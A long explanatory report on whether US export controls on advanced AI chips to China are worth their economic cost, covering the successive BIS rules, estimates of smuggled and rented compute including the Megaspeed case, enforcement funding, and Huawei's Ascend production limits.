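# Are AI Chip Export Controls Worth Their Economic Cost? What National Security Analysts Have Found

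## What do the controls restrict, and how can their worth be judged?

An export control requires a company to get government permission, called a licence, before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. National security analysts disagree about whether the security gained is worth what American and allied companies lose. The rules have changed direction several times, so it matters which version an analyst is judging.

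### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and building or using one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip suits this work because it does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor is good at many kinds of task but handles only a few calculations at a time.

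In training, a developer builds a model by running enormous amounts of text or images through it and adjusting its numbers a little after each batch. Inference means running the finished model for users, and every answer uses more chip time. Compute, the capacity available for both jobs, therefore limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments its researchers can try and how many customers it can serve. Compute is expensive. In December 2025, Gregory Allen, then a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that a leading chip cost $25,000 to $60,000. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, also noted that the largest cluster in March 2025 held more than 200,000 of these chips.

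A chip's usefulness depends on more than its arithmetic speed. A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. In CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher report that HBM raises bandwidth more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second with conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes. The links between chips also matter, because thousands of chips have to work together on one training run. BIS has at different times based rules on all three properties.

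Because chips differ so much, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its performance relative to one Nvidia H100. The compute gap is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. It can vary widely depending on whether the analyst counts this year's purchases or all installed chips, and whether capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad counts as Chinese.

### The rules since October 2022

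BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. As BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts, they covered advanced chips and computers containing them. They also covered equipment for making chips. BIS restricted a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second on the chip's link to other chips.

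Nvidia quickly found a legal way around the rule. It slowed the links on its A100 and H100, left their arithmetic speed largely alone, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 for chips with enough performance per unit of area, which brought both products under control. It also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries to make it harder to ship chips to China through third parties. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the new limits, she would "control it the very next day."

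Nvidia did redesign, producing the H20, a weakened chip for China. It had much less arithmetic speed than the H100 but plenty of memory bandwidth, which suits it to inference. It stayed legal to export until April 2025. A December 2024 BIS rule restricted HBM itself and tightened the controls on equipment. In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

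In April 2025 the new administration required a licence for the H20, which blocked sales, but in July it said it would allow them. In December 2025 President Trump also approved sales of the H200, a standard Nvidia chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20.

BIS wrote the H200 terms into a rule on 13 January 2026. It now decides export applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Sellers must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. The chips must pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which lets the United States collect a 25 percent tariff. Buyers must disclose who will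 use the chips remotely. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the terms would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026. Actual purchases also depend on Beijing, which has discouraged them.

The most recent rule concerns remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet. Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could often rent one in Southeast Asia. BIS moved against this at a time when, as McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies. The bureau's interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19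 November. (The text says "super intelligence" where earlier rules said "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the official term.)

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will supply significant compute to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, counted across linked data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than in the clusters that train leading models. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".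 BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shopping sites and social media.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It remains legally unclear whether the controls cover renting chips located in the United States, since nothing crosses a border. Tang and Tran point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, as an attempt to give BIS explicit authority over cloud services.

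In early December 2026 the November rule still stood, but Congress was considering further restrictions. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The administration's stated policy is already to keep Blackwell chips out of China, though Nvidia has proposed a China version called the B30A. The act would remove the president's discretion over such sales for that period, but would not affect the case-by-case H200 licences. The Chip Security Act, also under negotiation for the defence bill, would require exporters to fit chips with a way to verify that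 they have not been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that a committee version gave the government up to a year to impose this requirement. None of the bills had become law by 5 December.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The controls restrict China's access to chips and to the equipment it needs to make its own. Allen considers the equipment controls the most important that the United States has imposed, and they are also older than the chip controls. The first Trump administration blocked the sale to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced processors, had reportedly ordered one in April 2018.

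Washington cannot run these controls alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment. In 2023, the Netherlands agreed to also restrict some older deep ultraviolet machines, which can make finer patterns if a chipmaker exposes each layer several times. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* claimed authority over equipment made abroad with American technology. BIS added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers at the same time.

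Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment hurt different companies and work at different speeds. A ban on the H20 costs Nvidia sales in the same quarter and reduces the compute available to Chinese firms within months. A ban on chipmaking equipment such as lithography machines costs ASML or American toolmakers such as Applied Materials sales, and its effect on China's chip output builds up over years. Someone could think one kind of control is worthwhile and the other a mistake, but people who say that export controls "work" or "have failed" usually don't specify which kind they mean.

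### The people making the judgements

Allen worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department before becoming founding director of the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS. He has since left, and SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen* lists him as founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent firm. CSIS (2023) disclosed that the centre started with $5 million from Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee who has founded and led software and AI companies. CSIS takes no policy positions, and Allen's views are his own. Others at CSIS have reached conclusions closer to the critics'. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls will cripple American equipment makers and cites a November 2024 CSIS study in support.

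Paul Scharre, then executive vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the October 2023 update a "difficult balancing act" between restricting China and burdening American business (CNAS, 2023). Lennart Heim, a compute researcher then at the research institute RAND, discussed the AI Diffusion Rule with Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank for science and innovation policy, have estimated how sales of Nvidia's better chips would affect the compute gap. David Feith, who argued for the controls in a Hudson Institute publication, calls compute China's principal chokepoint in AI.

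### What a verdict needs

Whether the controls are worth their cost depends on four quantities: the compute they have denied to China, the security value of that denial, the sales and research that American and allied firms have lost, and how much, if at all, the controls have sped up domestic substitution, which is China's replacement of foreign chips and tools with its own. Estimating each one involves a guess, because it means comparing the actual world with one in which Washington never imposed the controls.

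The compute denied to China is the amount it would have had without controls (C₀) minus the amount it has (C₁). Analysts can estimate C₁, with difficulty, but C₀ is harder to estimate, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has one million H100-equivalents. If it would otherwise have had 1.5 million, the controls have denied it a third of its potential compute. If it would have had four million, they have denied it three quarters. Allen leans towards a high C₀. He thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been in China. His best evidence is what Chinese executives have said. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. This shows that the bans hurt, but not how many chips Liang and his competitors would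 have bought, or how many Nvidia could have supplied while customers everywhere were queuing for them.

The security value is the hardest of the four to measure. BIS justifies the November rule by the danger that advanced models could help a hostile state develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. To value preventing this, an analyst has to guess what China's armed forces and intelligence services would have done with more compute. They might have received a good deal of it, or they might already have had enough, in which case the shortage falls mainly on commercial services. The value also depends on the government's aim, since a two-year delay would succeed in slowing China down but fail as a cap. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should hold "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Tang and Tran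 find the present aim unclear, since Washington may want to cap Chinese capability, to slow it, or just to shape the conditions in which it grows.

Lost sales are hard to measure even though companies publish their revenue by region. The loss is what Nvidia would have sold in China without the controls minus what it did sell, and Beijing was already trying to reduce purchases of foreign technology. According to Allen, before the 2022 controls it had ordered government agencies and many state-owned firms to eliminate non-Chinese technology within three years. Companies also sell other customers some of the goods that China cannot buy. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for chips and does not model China separately. Estimating the effect on research also requires guessing whether a company as profitable as Nvidia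 would have spent the extra income on better chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025) reports Allen's view that the controls have so far helped American chip firms keep their lead.

China meant to build its own chip industry anyway, so domestic substitution counts against the controls only to the extent that they sped it up. The memory-chip maker YMTC shows how hard it is to isolate that effect. In 2019, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its production. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen what Washington did to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2018 and feared it would be next. It is therefore unclear whether that effort should count against the controls. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese firms and officials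 want self-sufficiency more, but argues that wanting it is different from achieving it faster.

These quantities also affect one another. Every H200 that Nvidia sells in China raises its revenue but reduces the compute that the controls deny China, so any assessment of the sale has to count both effects. Substitution has a slower effect, because each good chip that Huawei makes reduces what the controls can deny in later years. An analyst who expects the decisive advances in AI within two or three years will therefore give most weight to the compute China lacks now, while one who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about the industry China is building.

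## How many restricted chips has China obtained anyway?

How much compute the controls deny China depends partly on how many chips Chinese companies get anyway. These companies bought some chips legally before Washington banned the sales, and they have also used smuggled chips and rented others in foreign data centres. Legal purchases are the best documented of the three and rentals are the worst, but no one has an exact count of either.

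### Buying before the ban

In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), Allen explains how the first rule went wrong. Officials expected the October 2022 thresholds to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied. They didn't realise that Nvidia builds its chips with fuses that it can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a faulty part. Nvidia could turn an A100 into an A800, which has slower links between chips, just by blowing fuses, and the H800 took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that these sales were defeating the rule, but BIS didn't ban the chips until ten months later.

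It is unclear how many AI chips China bought in the meantime. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023, but that total includes chips rarely used for AI. The purchases mattered to DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model on H800s. Allen finds this plausible because many of the company's techniques suit chips with slow connections to each other, though he doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also had H100s, which were banned.

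Chinese companies then bought the H20 in bulk. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that China already had about one million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. IFP argued that the order probably broke a rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, and in April the US government stopped the sales. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At the price implied by the $16 billion order, that would be about 1.5 million chips.

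How much computing power these H20s provide depends on what they are used for. Epoch AI compares chips by arithmetic speed and counts the 1.5 million H20s as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. But IFP rates the H20 as 20 percent faster than the H100 for inference, so the same chips could do the work of 1.8 million H100s. Estimates based on arithmetic speed can therefore greatly understate how much the H20s helped Chinese companies run models for users.

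Allen told a House subcommittee that Washington repeatedly chooses to give buyers time to stock up, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). It signalled its December 2024 memory controls months ahead, and Huawei used the time to stockpile. More recently, Beijing has held back legal purchases, restricting H20 imports after Washington allowed them again in July 2025. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, David Peters, told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

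### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after the A800 and H800 went off the market. Allen's CSIS report found no public evidence of it before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024.

Researchers have since made several estimates of the total. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated how many chips smugglers could move if they made a serious effort. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Timothy Fist estimated how many they actually moved in 2024. Epoch AI extended the count to the end of 2025. The latest figure comes from *No Red Flags* (2026), an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It measures the chips by the electrical power they use.

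| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | Chips that smugglers could move | Per year, forecast | Thousands to tens of thousands | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | Chips smuggled | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | H100-equivalents smuggled | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
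| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | Power used by restricted Nvidia chips in China | Not stated | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is higher than the CNAS figure of 140,000 largely because it includes 2025 and is measured in H100 equivalents. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. It adds 280,000 chips for 2025, many of them Blackwells, which count as more than one H100 each.

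The 2023 forecast came from simulations of smuggling routes, which assumed that BIS would keep roughly the same enforcement budget. It predicted that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. For the 2024 estimate, Grunewald and Fist ran a simulation that extrapolated from actual cases of large-scale smuggling that six news outlets had reported. Their median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 percent.

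As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several brokers may advertise the same chips, or chips they don't have, while a large private deal may never appear online.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up public allegations that chips had been diverted from legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. Its second method multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the volume each might handle. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second. Averaging the two sets of simulations gave 660,000,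 or about a third of China's compute.

The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. If the known cases account for 200,000 H100-equivalents that actually reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and two million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considers that whole range of rates plausible and settles on a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It's hard to know whether chip smuggling resembles either.

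Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. In the larger one, the Justice Department has indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Prosecutors allege that most of the front company's orders went to China, but the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth of servers that did. The other case involves Megaspeed, and prosecutors had brought no charges in it when Epoch AI wrote. By comparison, the count of 1,776 H100s in the case against a company called Hao Global comes from a plea deal, but it is less than 1 percent of the total.

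The similar results do not independently confirm each other. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, but he started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI also took its method of counting sellers and several assumptions from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, the later estimates partly share the error.

Trade statistics are a more independent source. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping there. This mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first sends them. A server that goes through Malaysia would appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal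 to sell. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

The estimate puts this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Assuming servers cost $400,000 and hold eight chips each, that is roughly 220,000 chips, which would use well under half of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and that outsiders can't check. A data centre needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the figure in H100-equivalents would be higher. This estimate is well above Epoch AI's median, though it also covers most of another year.

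These differences matter a lot for the compute gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies have 12 million H100-equivalents installed and Chinese companies have three million, of which one million are smuggled. The gap is 4 to 1, but without the smuggled chips it would be 6 to 1, or 1.5 times as large. In general, removing a share *s* of China's compute multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − *s*). The range in Epoch AI's report implies that smugglers supplied about 20 to 57 percent of China's installed compute, so removing it could multiply the gap by 1.2 to 2.3. But Chinese companies would replace some of the lost chips with Huawei's, or rent more computing power abroad, so ending smuggling would probably widen the gap by less.

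### Renting abroad, and the Megaspeed case

Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor the $11 billion trade figure from Nanos and colleagues includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China therefore has more usable compute than a count of chips on its territory would suggest, even if that count includes every smuggled chip.

Megaspeed may have been involved in both renting and smuggling. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, describes its rise in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting. In October 2023, BIS extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly incorporated Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and within four days Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and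 ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company.

Press investigations cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The smuggling allegations concern the other 50,000 or so, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. The 86,000 may matter more, since Megaspeed could have legally rented them to Chinese customers under the rules then in force.

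In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of commenting on their open investigation into Megaspeed. It began in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police have found no offence, but investigations continue. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers. In its rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

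On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his statement for a Senate hearing two days later, he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, notes that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second statement. At the hearing, Huang accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

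Neither denial helps much in estimating how many chips China obtained. Senators repeatedly asked how many had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". It is also unclear what the government had told Nvidia. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show this.

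### Are the controls failing, or just poorly enforced?

Leakage on this scale could mean that chip controls don't work, or that the United States has never properly enforced them. The smuggling counts against the first explanation, because people only smuggle what they can't buy more cheaply. There was little reason to smuggle while the A800 was legal, but there is now. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A Chinese company that pays double gets half as much compute for its money, so the controls can hurt it even when it evades them.

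But the high prices also attract more smugglers, so tighter controls partly undermine themselves. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking H20 sales.

There is good evidence that BIS is underfunded. In June 2025 its annual budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million, according to CNAS. Only about $55 million went to export enforcement. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million in profit. They think fines could more than pay for a larger budget, since several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of over $200 million. In *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to a House committee, Allen (2025) blamed Congress for giving BIS "grossly inadequate resources" and said it also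 needed more skilled staff and better data analysis.

Detecting large-scale smuggling might not cost much. In its 2023 paper, CNAS proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips and ask owners to produce a random sample of them. If 10,000 of one million exported chips had gone to China, each check would have a 1 percent chance of picking a missing chip, and 229 checks would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²²⁹). CNAS estimated that a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million, about 5 percent of BIS's 2023 budget.

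Far fewer checks would have been enough to expose smuggling as extensive as Epoch AI estimates. Its median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. If the same share of registered chips were missing, 76 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one. This assumes that the register is complete and that owners can't fool the inspectors, though smugglers have already done so, according to Allen's CSIS report. After discovering that a chip was missing, BIS would know which buyer to investigate and which future sales to stop, but it wouldn't get the chip back.

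The Megaspeed case suggests that money would solve only part of the problem. Nvidia reportedly put the company on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire sees this as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. Hanson reports that Nvidia's Huang acknowledged in a Senate statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". According to IFP, chip companies have little incentive to build location checks into their chips because they profit indirectly from smuggling.

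Companies can respond quickly when the government does act. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans, according to Nanos and colleagues. It's too early to tell whether the trade will move elsewhere, but the response suggests that Washington has some control over leakage.

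A larger enforcement budget would help most against smuggling. It would not have prevented sales of A800s, H800s and H20s, which were legal because BIS had set its thresholds in the wrong place and was slow to correct them. It also would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, because the rules generally allowed this until November 2026.

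## How far has Huawei come, and did the controls speed it up?

The more AI chips Huawei can make, the less it matters whether Chinese companies can smuggle Nvidia's or rent them abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they will supply less than 4 percent of the compute of the chips Nvidia makes this year. Supporters take that gap as evidence that the controls work. Critics think Huawei would be even weaker if Washington had let Huawei's customers keep buying from Nvidia.

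### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei designs its chips but relies on SMIC to manufacture the processors and on other companies for HBM. Both are scarce, largely because of the controls on chipmaking equipment.

Since SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, it makes its best chips with older ones, which can't pack transistors as tightly. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

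Most of the processors SMIC makes for Huawei also have defects. A chipmaker prints many copies of a processor, called dies, on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. A source told Allen, for his March 2025 CSIS report, that only about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on an SMIC wafer worked fully, a yield of 20 percent. The Financial Times had reported 40 percent, but Allen's sources rejected that figure. He suspects it included dies that work at reduced performance. Nvidia's yield from TSMC was about 41.5 percent when it moved to a similar process in 2020.

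Random defects lower the yield of large dies most, because a larger die is more likely to contain one. For a wafer with *D* defects per square centimetre and dies of area *A*, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−*AD*). A 20 percent yield on Huawei's older 6.66-square-centimetre dies implies a *D* of about 0.24. The dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, are about 4 square centimetres. At the same defect rate, 38 percent of them would work, and SMIC would get nearly twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

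This probably explains why the Ascend 950 has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire took the decline as a sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC might have made most or all of the earlier dies. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C.

A shortage of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers of material limited SMIC's output more than lithography did. By December 2024, Allen's sources said, SMIC had enough Dutch lithography machines to print 85,000 advanced wafers a month at two plants, but it was making only 20,000 of the kind Huawei needed. Washington had banned some of the American tools only for certain buyers and uses. Two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools after telling American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips. In early 2025 SMIC acquired their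 unused tools, along with some from a Huawei plant.

SMIC then aimed for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Allen calculated that this would be enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, before packaging losses, if SMIC made nothing else. Huawei's output has been far lower, partly because SMIC also makes phone processors and processors for other customers, but mainly because Huawei doesn't have enough memory.

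### The chips from TSMC and the stock of memory

The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but shell companies later ordered Ascend dies from TSMC and passed them on, so for a time Huawei did not have to rely only on SMIC. Government officials told Allen that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies this way, and McGuire estimates nearly 3 million. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese company that has denied doing business with Huawei. Each 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips failed when Huawei's suppliers joined the dies to the memory, so 2 million dies would make about 750,000 finished chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department limited advanced chip production to approved customers, which should make the scheme hard to repeat.

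The long delay before the HBM ban let Huawei stockpile memory, which Allen likens to planning a surprise attack and then "attacking without the surprise". Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so after packaging losses Huawei had enough for about a million chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

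Its estimate of this year's production shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. Half have a slower type of memory, so Huawei designed them for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. That stage needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

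SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's main memory maker, to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI calculates that Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, slightly more than the 880,000 it will make this year. That estimate may be too low, because it excludes smuggled HBM and any chips with slower memory.

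### How good are the chips, and how many are there?

Huawei's best chip is about four years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 does half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh as much as the B300, a Blackwell chip. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where the 950DT roughly matches the H100 and has half as much as the B300. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets as much bandwidth per dollar as with a B300. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive for inference, which bandwidth often limits, than for training.

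In December 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* concluded from Huawei's published plans that it would have no match for the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. McGuire reached the same conclusion. Huawei may now do it sooner, because in September 2026 it brought forward the training version of the relevant chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. That would mean early 2027, though Huawei admitted when it announced the change that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its new plans aim for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the old plans. Part of the gain comes from designing the chips for less precise arithmetic, which is faster. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, take the new plans into account and still expect Huawei to be around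 four years behind through 2030.

Specifications overstate what customers get from an Ascend, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Inference has gone better. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware, but in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already carrying substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. Training also shows signs of progress. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*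 examines.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would make. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected 200,000 that year. McGuire's main scenario was 400,000 in 2025 and a million in 2026, and he doubled both numbers for a deliberately aggressive scenario. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for 2025, matching his aggressive scenario, and 1.5 million for 2026, halfway between the two. But McGuire was about right on the gap with Nvidia, predicting that Huawei would make at most 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

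The 2026 number is still an estimate. It agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because half of Epoch AI's total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI also calls its figure for smuggled memory "highly speculative".

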